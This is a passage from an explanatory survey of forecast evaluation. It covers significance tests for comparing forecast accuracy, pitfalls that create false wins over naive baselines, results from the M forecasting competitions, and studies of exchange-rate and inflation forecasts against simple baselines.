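The comparison used the same 19 methods and eight forecast origins at both levels, and the production method ranked 2nd on the total and 17th on individual customers. Customers' swings mostly cancel in the total, which moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Almost any method can forecast a series that smooth. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers into 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups, the production method's rank worsened at every step.

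The winner on individual customers changed with the summary. RMSSE in this table is the squared-error counterpart of MASE.

| Summary | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSSE | DeepAR, a neural network trained on all customers | 0.806 |
| Mean MASE | TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained forecaster | 0.926 |
| Average rank | IMAPA, a method for series with many zeros | 10.33 |
| Share of cases better than the production method | FlowState, a pretrained forecaster | 76% |

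The best method by RMSSE also varied by customer type. N-HiTS, another neural network, was best for customers with smooth demand, IMAPA for those with infrequent purchases of steady size, and DeepAR for the two remaining types.

The seasonal naive forecast has a mean MASE of 1.235. Eleven methods score between 1 and 1.235, so they look worse than the reference although their average error is lower. The reference is also weak on individual customers. The median of the last twelve months scores 0.979 and a weighted average of recent months 0.988. TimesFM's MASE is 25% below that of the seasonal naive forecast but only 5% below that of the twelve-month median, so a one-line rule gives most of the apparent gain. The study included neither a last-value forecast nor an ARIMA model, so it doesn't show whether the best methods would beat those.

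Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison on Walmart sales data from the M5 forecasting competition. A baseline like their production method ranked first of seven methods on total sales and last on individual products in each store. On Australian tourism data, where even the regional series are smooth, it again went from first to last, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better.

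They also tested a rule that averages the three methods with the lowest past errors for each customer. On average RMSSE, it closed 55% of the gap between always using the production method and choosing the best method with hindsight. Always using DeepAR closed 52%, so choosing methods separately for each customer added little. Their first analysis had found the rule worse than the production method, but its scores were not comparable because they had divided the rule's errors by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error and the other methods' errors by that forecast's root mean squared error.

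### The Diebold-Mariano test

A method can have a lower average error than a baseline by luck. Diebold and Mariano (1995) proposed a test based on the difference between the two absolute (or squared) errors for each forecast:

$$d_t = |e_{1,t}| - |e_{2,t}|, \qquad \text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{LR}/n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference over n forecasts and $\hat\sigma^2_{LR}$ is its long-run variance, which allows for correlation between neighbouring differences. This correlation matters for forecasts more than one step ahead. For example, two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of shocks, so their errors are similar. For h-step forecasts, the variance usually includes correlations up to lag h − 1.

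The test rejects equal accuracy too often in small samples. Researchers therefore often multiply the statistic by a correction from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, as *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) does for about 200 forecasts of inflation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

They then compare the result to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 50 forecasts at h = 12, the factor is 0.77, so a statistic of 2.4 falls to 1.85 and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

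The correction doesn't help if the differences stay correlated for much longer than h steps. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test first fails to detect real differences and then, beyond a certain level of correlation, rejects equal accuracy even when the methods are equally accurate. The test can also miss a method that is better in one period and worse in another, because the differences cancel. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes the fluctuation test, which instead compares accuracy within shorter windows.

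Pooling many series can make even small differences statistically significant. Islam and Mohammed's test used 126 errors for the market total and 66,068 for individual customers, and most of the customer-level results had p-values below 0.0001. But the customers' errors cover the same months, so one shock can affect thousands of them at once. When Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences within each month and tested the 25 monthly averages, all 19 methods were still significantly better than the production method. A study with smaller margins could lose significance in this check.

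### When the rival contains the baseline

An AR(4) model becomes an AR(1) if its last three weights are zero, and an AR(1) becomes a random walk if its constant is zero and its weight is one. Statisticians say that the larger model nests the smaller one. If the smaller model is correct, estimating the larger one's extra coefficients makes its forecasts noisier. The Diebold-Mariano test then tends to favour the baseline, even though the two models would forecast equally well if their coefficients were known exactly. As the training sample grows, the two forecasts also become almost identical, so the usual critical values no longer apply.

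Clark and West (2007) remove the estimation noise before testing. Let $\hat y_1$ be the baseline forecast, $\hat y_2$ the larger model's forecast, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their errors. The adjusted difference is

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 + (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2 = 2\,e_1(\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)$$

The right-hand side follows because $e_2 = e_1 - (\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)$. It is positive when the larger model moves its forecast in the direction of the baseline's error. If the baseline is correct, its error is unpredictable and the average is zero. The test is one-sided, and a large positive average is evidence that the extra terms help predict the outcome.

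Passing this test is a weaker result than beating the baseline. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, gives the test's null hypothesis as equal accuracy in the population, meaning when the coefficients are known. A model can therefore pass even if its actual forecasts have larger errors than the baseline's. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses the test to compare forecasts of stock returns with their historical mean and also reports the reduction in squared error, and readers need both results. The test's adjustment relies on the algebra of squared errors, so it doesn't carry over directly to MAE.

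### Rank tests across many series

The Friedman test compares several methods on many series. It ranks the methods on each series and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi procedure gives the smallest difference in average rank that is significant, called the critical difference. For k methods and N series it is

$$\text{CD} = q_k\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

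where $q_k$ is a tabulated value that grows with k. For a naive forecast, an AR model and an ARIMA model, $q_3$ is 2.34 at the 5% level. Their average ranks must then differ by about 0.6 with 30 series and by 0.06 with 3,000.

In the marketplace study, the critical difference was 0.37, and five methods had average ranks within that distance of the best. The procedure assumes independent cases, but each customer contributed up to eight forecast origins. Using one random origin per customer widened the critical difference to 0.92, and with that threshold the simple weighted average of recent months also cannot be distinguished from the best-ranked method.

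*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Koning and colleagues, who found that many of the differences between entries in the M3 forecasting competition were not statistically significant. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the result also depends on which methods are compared, because adding poor methods can widen the critical difference and make mediocre ones look as good as the best.

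### How large an edge a test can detect

A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was small. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) derives the smallest average difference that a paired test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time:

$$\delta = \frac{s\,(a+b)}{\sqrt n}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, and a and b are the 97.5th and 80th percentiles of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 52 forecasts, δ is about 0.40s.

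Turning this into a percentage of the MAE requires a value for s. Suppose the changes in a series are independent and normal, and a rival method can predict part of each change while the naive forecast predicts none of it. The formula then gives these results for one-step forecasts:

| Number of forecasts | Smallest detectable reduction in MAE |
|---|---|
| 52 | 27% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 4% |
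| 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% |

A year of weekly forecasts can confirm only a very large advantage over the naive forecast. Adding more series helps if their errors are fairly independent.

Detecting an improvement over the naive forecast takes far more data for share prices. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, note that reported models usually explain less than 1% of the variance of daily returns. Explaining 1% reduces the MAE by only 0.5%, and detecting that takes about 4,700 forecasts, or nearly 19 years of trading days. In Sitaula and Opitz's comparison on the S&P 500, the Diebold-Mariano test showed no significant difference between the naive forecast and either of two groups of averaged networks. They concluded that 966 test days were too few to show a meaningful difference, so the result doesn't show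 that the networks were as good as the naive forecast.

Two other studies also show that tests detect differences better with more forecasts. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) forecasts the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity. It calculated, before running the pretrained models, that a test could detect a difference in error of 2.99 percentage points with 14 forecast origins and 0.41 points with 361. *ForeComp* (2026) simulates comparisons between a forecast of zero and a rolling average, using squared error. In one setting, the test detected a real one-step difference 7% of the time with 25 forecasts, 22% with 175 and 89% with 1,000.

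### Evaluation errors that create false wins

A significance test can't correct a faulty comparison. Leakage, for example, can give a method a repeatable advantage in the test that disappears in use. One source of leakage is shuffled cross-validation, which picks validation points at random, so a model may train on values from both before and after the point it predicts. *EasyResearch* (2026) tried this on five random walks. Shuffled cross-validation chose a machine-learning model every time, and all five models did worse on later data than the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. A rolling-origin comparison chose the naive forecast on four of the five. Hewamalage and colleagues note that shuffling can be valid for a pure autoregression on stationary data if the model leaves no correlation in its errors, but a random walk is not stationary.

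Training a model on many series can leak future information in another way. If the series end on different dates, one may include a recession or an epidemic that lies in the future of another. Hewamalage and colleagues give the M3 and M4 competition data as examples. A pretrained forecaster's training data may also include the test data.

When a comparison uses a single forecast origin, a lucky result can look like consistent accuracy. Suppose a method predicts a small steady rise on a random walk with no drift. If the series happens to rise over the next twelve steps, the method beats the naive forecast at most of them. Those wins come from the same few shocks, so they are closer to one lucky result than to twelve. A single origin may also fall in an unusual period, such as the Christmas sales season.

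Any competent method can beat an unsuitable baseline by a large margin. Unsuitable baselines include non-seasonal baselines on seasonal data, badly built ARIMA models, and the last value on series that swing up and down at every step. Hewamalage and colleagues compare two forecasts with similar MAEs whose errors relative to the naive forecast average 0.25 and 4.46, mainly because the naive forecast did badly in the first case. Reporting several simple baselines makes it easier to spot a margin that comes from an unsuitable baseline.

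Testing on only a few series also produces false wins, especially if researchers try many methods. A method no better than the baseline has about a one-in-eight chance of beating it on all of three independent series. If researchers try ten such methods independently, there is about a 74% chance that at least one wins on all three. Gogas simulated random walks and found that reporting whichever of ten models did best on the test data led to a false claim of success in 32% of data sets. Choosing the model on the training data, testing it once against a naive baseline and correcting for the number of models tried reduced this to between 0 and 1%, but made real improvements somewhat harder to detect.

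## Results from forecasting competitions

The organisers of a forecasting competition hold back the last part of each series, collect forecasts for it and score them all on the same values. The best-known competitions are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has run with colleagues since 1982. The organisers compute the baselines themselves, so entrants cannot make their own forecasts look better by building weak baselines.

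| Competition | Series | Steps ahead | Main measure | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | 6 yearly, 8 quarterly, 18 monthly | Five, including mean percentage error | Experts running 24 methods |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | The same, and 8 for other series | sMAPE | 24 methods |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | 6 to 48, depending on frequency | Half sMAPE, half MASE | 50 complete entries |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | 28 days | Weighted RMSSE | 5,507 teams |
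| M6 (2022–23) | 100 shares and funds | Four weeks, 12 times | Ranked probability score | 163 teams |

M2, in 1993, used only 29 series. None of the M competitions ranked entrants on plain MAE. The sMAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the actual value and the forecast, so it ranks methods much as MAE does on a series whose level changes little. M4 comes closest to an MAE ranking because it used MASE, which is a scaled MAE. M5 used squared errors and M6 scored probabilities, so their results don't carry over directly to MAE comparisons.

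### Simple methods against Box-Jenkins

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon applied a range of methods to 111 series and found that simple ones did well against Box and Jenkins's ARIMA method. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) point out that this study had no entrants, since the researchers supplied every method themselves. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*, statisticians at the time said the results were impossible.

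Following suggestions from that debate, the 1982 competition had experts run the methods. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) report in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* that Box-Jenkins modelling took more than an hour per series on average. The organiser therefore let that method and two others cover only every ninth series, 111 in all.

The main simple rival to Box-Jenkins was single exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data. On the 111 M1 series, Box-Jenkins ranked 0.09 places worse on average, less than the 0.36 needed for significance at the 1% level. On yearly series it ranked 1.13 places better, but the threshold there was 1.27. The difference was not significant in any category of data. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) write that the simple models were more accurate than ARIMA in the 1979 study, M1 and M2. For M1, the rank tests support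 only the weaker claim that an hour of expert work per series brought no detectable gain.

The competition also included Naive 2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. It did fairly well against some of the sophisticated methods, which the organisers thought extrapolated too much trend. A simple average of the forecasts from six automatic methods was more accurate than any of the six. The organisers also computed the MAE but left it out of the paper.

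### ARIMA in M3

M3 had an automatic ARIMA entry from the commercial program Forecast Pro. Its sMAPE, in per cent, shows how much its success depended on the type of data:

| Method | Yearly (645 series) | Quarterly (756) | Monthly (1,428) | Other (174) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 17.88 | 9.95 | 16.91 | 6.30 | 15.47 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 17.73 | 10.26 | 14.81 | 5.06 | 14.01 |
| Average of three smoothing methods | 17.07 | 9.22 | 14.48 | 4.56 | 13.52 |
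| Theta | 16.90 | 8.96 | 13.85 | 4.41 | 13.01 |

ARIMA beat Naive 2 by 12% on monthly data and 1% on yearly data, but lost to it by 3% on quarterly data. The average of three exponential smoothing methods beat ARIMA on every type of data.

The winner, Theta, had an error 16% below that of Naive 2 but only 4% below that of the smoothing average. Researchers later showed that Theta is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift, which is an ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant. An ARIMA search could therefore have produced similar forecasts on seasonally adjusted data. The ARIMA search's error was 8% higher than Theta's, and much of that gap probably comes from selecting and estimating models on short series.

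R's later automatic ARIMA function has a MASE of 1.45 on the same data, which is better than the Forecast Pro entry (1.54) but worse than automatically chosen exponential smoothing (1.43) and Theta (1.39). Averaging the ARIMA and smoothing forecasts gives 1.40. These later scores deserve some scepticism, because M3 results also helped to decide R's default settings. Exponential smoothing did worse than ARIMA on the yearly series but better on the seasonal ones, possibly because there are so many candidate seasonal ARIMA models that the search often picks a poor one.

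### Were the M3 gaps real?

The M3 organisers compared average scores without formal tests. Koning and colleagues (2005) added tests that compared each method's average rank with that of the best method. They concluded that some methods were significantly better than others, and confirmed that complex methods had no general advantage. Later work cites them mainly for finding that many differences between entries were not significant.

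M3 had enough data to separate good methods from poor ones, but not to rank the leaders reliably. By the Nemenyi formula, the average ranks of two of its 24 methods must differ by about 0.7 places to be significant across all 3,003 series, and by about 1.4 places across the 645 yearly series. A gap like the one between Theta (13.01) and Forecast Pro's automatic method (13.19) is weak evidence of which would do better on new series.

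### M4 and the weak spot in daily data

M4 was much larger. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory* reports 248 registered individuals and teams, 50 of which forecast all 100,000 series. The official score, OWA, was the average of a method's sMAPE and MASE, each divided by Naive 2's value on the same measure. R's automatic ARIMA scored 0.903, close to exponential smoothing (0.908), Theta (0.897) and Comb (0.898), which averages three smoothing methods.

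Those averages hide large differences between frequencies. This table gives the MASE of each method:

| Frequency | Series | Last value | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Comb | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.28 | 2.98 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
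| Weekly | 359 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.43 | 2.36 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.41 | 3.20 | 3.45 |
| Hourly | 414 | 11.61 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 0.94 | 4.58 | 0.89 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.04 | 2.06 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.54 |

On yearly, quarterly and monthly series, ARIMA's error was 14 to 23% lower than that of the last-value forecast. On hourly series, only ARIMA and the winning method beat the seasonal naive forecast. On daily series, ARIMA's error was 4% higher than the last-value forecast's and the winning method's was 5% higher, and no method in the table beat the last-value forecast by more than about 2%.

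*Benchmark Results*, part of temporalcv's software documentation, provides a rough check using plain MAE and finds the same two extremes. The naive forecast is best on M4's daily data, and automatic ARIMA is best on the hourly data, where it beats naive by 31%. It uses a season length of 12 even for daily and hourly series, so its seasonal naive results for those series are not a fair baseline.

The winner was Slawek Smyl of Uber, whose method fitted exponential smoothing to each series and trained a recurrent neural network across many series. Its sMAPE was 9% lower than Comb's. Seventeen entries did at least as well as Comb, and 12 of those were combinations of mostly statistical methods. A median of four standard forecasts, one of them automatic ARIMA, came sixth with an OWA only 3% higher than the winner's. ARIMA was thus more useful as part of an average than on its own.

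### M5 and the 7.5% who beat exponential smoothing

In M5, teams forecast daily unit sales at ten Walmart stores. There were 30,490 combinations of product and store, and adding these up by department, category, store and state gave 42,840 series on 12 levels. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared the teams with 24 baselines, including ARIMA models. The most accurate baseline fitted an exponential smoothing model to each product in each store and added up the forecasts.

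Only 48.4% of the 5,507 teams beat the last-value forecast, even though it was very poor here. The forecast origin fell on a Sunday, so the method repeated weekend sales for all 28 days. Fewer teams beat the seasonal naive forecast (35.8%) and the smoothing baseline (7.5%).

Two features of the competition make the teams look worse than they were. First, 2,939 teams submitted only during an earlier practice phase, and many of them had probably given up before the test. If all 415 teams that beat the smoothing baseline were among the 2,568 that submitted during the test phase, they made up 16% of that group. Second, teams often chose badly among their own forecasts. If each team had picked its best submission, 12.2% would have beaten the smoothing baseline. Makridakis and colleagues attribute the poor choices to misleading validation scores.

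The winner's error was 22.4% below that of the smoothing baseline, and four other teams beat the baseline by more than 20%. The published scores for each level imply that about 93% of the winner's lead came from only 154 series. Those series made up the top nine of the 12 levels, and because each level counted for one twelfth of the score, they counted for three quarters of it.

| Level | Smoothing baseline | Winner | Reduction in error |
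|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales (1 series) | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Store and department (70 series) | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product in each store (30,490 series) | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

Ranking methods on each series separately gives similar results. Among the top 50 teams and the smoothing baseline, the baseline had the 42nd-best average rank, ahead of nine teams, including the competition's runner-up. The winner came 13th. The official score gave more weight to products with high sales revenue, and the leading teams tuned their methods to it.

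The M5 organisers rejected absolute errors because many of the product series are mostly zeros, and mean absolute error (MAE) is a poor guide to accuracy on such series. The M5 results therefore can't show which method would have won on MAE. Many of the leading methods were trained to forecast the mean, so they would probably have needed retraining to do well on MAE.

### Why machine learning lost M4 and won M5

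All six purely machine-learning entries in M4 lost to Comb, and five of them lost to Naive 2. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* cites an earlier study, from 2018, in which machine-learning methods also lost to statistical ones on the M3 series. Two years after M4, machine learning took the top five places in M5. Four of the five winners used LightGBM, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third-placed team averaged 43 recurrent neural networks.

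Differences in the data explain much of the reversal. A typical yearly series in M4 had about 30 observations, very few for a flexible model. The series came from unrelated sources and different dates, and entrants had no other information about them. M5 provided more than five years of daily sales for related products over the same dates, along with prices, holidays and the days when people could use food benefits. Essentially all of the top 50 teams trained models on many series together, so a model could learn from thousands of products how sales respond to a price cut.

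Information about promotions and events accounts for only part of the winner's gain. Adding it reduced the error of an exponential smoothing baseline by 5.7% and that of an ARIMA baseline by 13%. The smoothing baseline improved by 25.5% on total sales but not at all on individual products in each store. Makridakis and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to training across series and to nonlinear models, but the competition didn't separate those two effects. Averaging also helped, as the winner built 220 models and used the average of six for each series.

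The M4 winner had already trained a network across series, and the runner-up had used boosted trees to learn from many series how to weight standard forecasts. The contrast between the two competitions therefore has less to do with statistics versus machine learning than with whether a method can learn from related series. An entrant with only one short series is still in the same position as the M4 entrants.

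### M6 and financial returns

In the M6 competition, which ran from early 2022 to early 2023, teams made forecasts before the outcomes were known. Every four weeks, they gave the probability that each of 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank in each fifth of the group by return. A separate part of the competition scored investment decisions.

The baseline gave every fifth a probability of 20%. It serves the same purpose here as the last value does for prices, since it assumes that nobody can tell which assets will do better. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities with the outcome and averages the squared differences over the five groups. For an asset that finishes in the lowest fifth, the baseline scores

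$$\frac{0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0}{5} = 0.24$$

The same calculation gives 0.12 for the second and fourth fifths and 0.08 for the middle one, and the top fifth has the same value as the bottom one. Since each fifth contains the same number of assets, the average is 0.16 whatever happens in the markets.

Of the 163 teams, 38 (23.3%) scored better than 0.16, and the best score was only about 2% lower than the baseline's. M6 did not measure prices or absolute errors, so its results cannot be used to judge the MAE of a last-value price forecast. They do show that entrants could predict little about relative returns when they could not test their methods on the outcome in advance.

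### Losing to a baseline and barely beating it

"Most entrants lost to the baseline" and "the best entrant barely beat it" are different findings, and the competitions disagree about the second:

| Competition | Baseline | Entrants that beat or matched it | Winner's reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Comb | 17 of 50 (34%) | 9% |
| M5 | Seasonal naive | 35.8% | 39% |
| M5 | Exponential smoothing | 7.5% | 22% |
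| M6 | Equal probabilities | 23.3% | About 2% |

In the M5 competition, more than 90% of teams did worse than the exponential smoothing benchmark, although a much better forecast was possible. In M6, most teams also did worse than the benchmark, but there was little room to improve on it. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a series is nearly unpredictable. The winner's margin over the benchmark is better evidence.

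The success rate is more useful than the winner's margin for judging a new method, because a researcher who proposes one is in the position of an ordinary entrant, and about two in three of those lost to a simple average in M4. The winner's margin is somewhat too optimistic as a guide, because the winner is the best of many entries on a single test period. In M5 that period was the same 28 days for every series, so one lucky guess about the overall level of sales would have improved a team's score on many series at once. Luck can't explain the whole margin, since 42 teams beat the smoothing baseline by more than 15%. But their results were not all independent, because participants shared about 650 scripts during the competition. Two of the top 50 teams had identical scores on all 12 levels.

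### Whether the series resemble real ones

In 1983, Paul Newbold objected to the idea that a single competition could settle which methods are best. The choice of series is one reason for caution. The M1 organisers chose their series by quota, to cover many types, and said that the sample was not random. R-bloggers' *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* notes that all the values were positive. This made it possible to compute percentage errors, but real data can include zeros, losses and negative temperatures.

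M4 drew similar complaints. Brundage (2019), a practitioner at Google, welcomed the competition in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* but saw differences between it and the problems practitioners work on. Other commentators asked for more representative, high-frequency data with a hierarchical structure and explanatory variables, and the organisers designed M5 partly to meet those requests.

M5 was more realistic than earlier competitions but narrower. Its data come from one retailer, Walmart, and the organisers say the findings can't be generalised far beyond retail sales. They also scored accuracy without linking it to Walmart's costs, so the results don't show whether a 3% improvement on individual products is worth a lot to a shop or nothing.

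M4's averages mostly reflect yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which make up 95% of the data. The yearly series alone contribute nearly half of ARIMA's average MASE because their scores are so high. For someone forecasting daily or hourly data, the results for that frequency are more relevant than the average. ARIMA had a higher error than the last-value forecast on daily series, but one of the lowest errors on hourly series.

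## Results for exchange rates, inflation, volatility and epidemics

Averages over thousands of competition series don't show why a baseline wins or loses. Economists and epidemiologists have tested forecasts of a few kinds of series for years, and their research shows how large the baseline's advantage was and whether later studies still found it.

### Exchange rates and the random walk

In the 1970s economists explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, inflation and trade. These models fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether the models could also forecast. They used monthly rates for the dollar against the German mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted average of currencies. With data starting in March 1973, they re-estimated every model each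 month from November 1976 to June 1981 and forecast 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead.

Meese and Rogoff used the last observed exchange rate as the baseline forecast. They gave the economic models the actual future values of money, income and the other inputs, an advantage no real forecaster has. Even so, in the main comparison, none of the models had a lower root mean squared error than the baseline at any horizon.

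A variant that used price levels instead of money supplies shows the size of the gap. Errors are approximate percentages, and each range covers three economic models.

| Dollar against | Last value's error, 1 month | Models' error relative to it | Last value's error, 12 months | Models' error relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.17 | 1.04–1.19 | 12.98 | 1.17–1.35 |
| Yen | 3.70 | 1.00–1.19 | 18.31 | 1.12–1.19 |
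| Pound | 2.56 | 1.00–1.15 | 9.96 | 1.23–1.48 |
| Trade-weighted average | 1.99 | 1.10–1.25 | 8.65 | 1.09–1.21 |

Autoregressions did no better as a group. Meese and Rogoff chose the number of lags by AIC, by BIC and by a formula based on sample size, and fitted the models to raw, detrended, seasonally adjusted and differenced data. The best exception was an autoregression on detrended data with the number of lags chosen by BIC, which beat the last value for the yen at 6 and 12 months but not for the other currencies.

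The forecasts ranked almost the same on mean absolute error (MAE) as on root mean squared error. The MAEs were 20 to 25% smaller, close to the 20% expected for normally distributed errors. Even an autoregression fitted by minimising absolute errors had a higher MAE than the last-value forecast.

The last value was still a poor forecast in absolute terms, with a typical miss of 18% for the yen a year ahead. Its 12-month errors were 3.9 to 4.9 times its one-month errors, while a random walk without drift would give 3.5. The currencies may have trended for long stretches, but the test period contains only four separate 12-month spans, too few to tell a trend from luck. The random walk with drift also did much worse than the last value for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar.

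Meese and Rogoff suggested that estimation error could explain why the autoregressions lost, and Hansen's results for series near a unit root support this. This explanation is less convincing for the economic models. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them, and the models still lost at horizons under 12 months. In their 1985 follow-up, *Was it Real?*, the dollar models did somewhat less badly during the Reagan years.

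The three bilateral rates were recorded on a single day of each month, but the trade-weighted rate was a monthly average. If a daily rate follows a random walk, consecutive changes in its monthly averages have a correlation of about 0.25. A forecaster who has only the averages can use this correlation to cut the naive forecast's one-month MAE by about 3%, even with no ability to predict the currency. A small gain on averaged data is therefore weak evidence of skill.

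### When exchange-rate models beat the last value

*Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013) reviewed decades of research and concluded that forecasting success depends on the predictor, horizon, period, model and test. The random walk without drift was consistently the hardest baseline to beat. Some apparent disagreements between studies come from the choice of baseline. For example, Meese and Rose (1991) reported relatively good results for nonlinear models against a random walk with drift, while two less favourable studies used a random walk without drift.

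Many of the gains also depended on the period studied. Mark found in 1995 that models based on money and income could predict exchange rates three to four years ahead, but the result disappeared when other researchers extended the sample by a few years. Statistical agencies keep revising their economic data, and a further study reproduced the result only with versions published within about two years of those Mark had used.

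Rossi judged two kinds of predictor more promising. The first, used in Taylor-rule models, is the inflation and output figures that guide central banks' interest rates, and it did best at short horizons. The second is a country's net foreign assets. Both work best in linear models with few coefficients. The disagreement about them arises partly because nested-model tests can favour a predictor even when its actual forecasts have larger errors than forecasts that repeat the last value.

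Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published ratios of a model's root mean squared error to the random walk's. The average ratio was 1.042, so the models did about 4% worse on average. They then estimated how the ratio changes with the features of a study:

| Feature | Approximate change in the ratio |
|---|---|
| Model based on purchasing power parity | −7% |
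| Daily or weekly data | −9% |
| Data pooled across countries | −3% |
| Each extra year of horizon | −2% |
| Nonlinear model | +5% |
| Model based on real interest rates | +9% |

Purchasing power parity is the idea that exchange rates move towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries. A 7% reduction from the average ratio would give about 0.97, slightly better than the last-value forecast. Rossi had found no success for purchasing power parity models at horizons under two to three years, and Jackson and Magkonis found no systematic gain from the Taylor-rule models that Rossi favoured. Their daily and weekly results are weak evidence because they make up only 2.4% of the sample.

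The average ratio of 1.042 probably makes the models look better than they are. Jackson and Magkonis excluded papers from low-ranked journals, and they found that studies in the top-ranked journals reported ratios about 3% lower than the rest, which they interpret as publication bias. The average also leaves out failed attempts that were never published.

Skill at predicting a currency's direction would reduce the MAE only slightly. Suppose changes are normally distributed and a forecaster gets the direction right 55% of the time, regardless of the size of the change. Moving the naive forecast about 0.11 standard deviations in the predicted direction then minimizes the MAE, lowering it by 0.7%. At 60% accuracy, the best adjustment lowers it by 2.6%. *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024) tested this kind of adjustment on eight financial series. The adjusted forecast generally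 beat the naive forecast on MAE and other measures when at least about 55% of the direction forecasts were right.

Recent methods still have difficulty beating the random walk on exchange rates. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), an ARIMA search on the Canadian dollar selected ARIMA(0,1,0), which is the random walk, and four kinds of decision-tree model failed to beat it.

### Inflation

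Inflation forecasters traditionally used the Phillips curve, which predicts rising inflation when unemployment is low. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared it with a naive forecast that inflation over the next four quarters would equal inflation over the last four, using US data from the previous 15 years. A textbook Phillips curve, two more elaborate versions and the Federal Reserve's own forecasts were all no more accurate than the naive forecast, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip.

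This baseline averages four quarters instead of using only the last value, and the difference turned out to be important. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) modelled quarterly inflation as a random walk plus temporary noise, which is an ARIMA(0,1,1). The size of the moving-average weight was about 0.28 for 1960 to 1983 and 0.66 for 1984 to 2004, so a much larger share of each shock was temporary in the later period.

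With normal shocks, these weights imply the following excess MAE over the best attainable forecast of average inflation in the next four quarters:

| Naive forecast | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 3% | 31% |
| Average of the last four quarters | 12% | 3% |

Atkeson and Ohanian's test covered years when averaging the last four quarters of inflation was almost as good as the best forecast. In the earlier period, this average reacted too slowly to lasting changes, and Stock and Watson found that its success didn't extend to that period or to short horizons. They also explained that calmer inflation after 1984 reduced every method's errors but made baselines harder to beat, because there was less movement left for a better method to predict.

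A short autoregression is a weak baseline for such data, just as four lags were too few for the price series in Marcellino, Stock and Watson's comparison. Stock and Watson's later survey, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008), found that Phillips curves forecast better than good single-series models in some episodes and worse in others.

The inflation surge that began in 2021 was a hard test for both baselines. This table uses December-to-December US consumer price inflation. The autoregressive forecast moves last year's rate halfway back to 2%.

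| Year | Actual | Last year's rate | Autoregressive | Always 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| MAE | | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

All three forecasts missed the start of the surge by at least five points. The naive forecast was the best for 2022, when inflation stayed high, and the autoregressive forecast was much better for 2023, when inflation fell.

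The autoregression's overall win depends on a weight of one half, which is easy to pick with hindsight. A model fitted to the quiet years before 2021 might well have had a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.2, its MAE is 2.4, the same as the naive forecast's. Four forecasts can't establish which method is better, but they show the risk of using outdated coefficients. A forecaster who re-estimated the weight every year would still have had only one or two unusual years to learn from.

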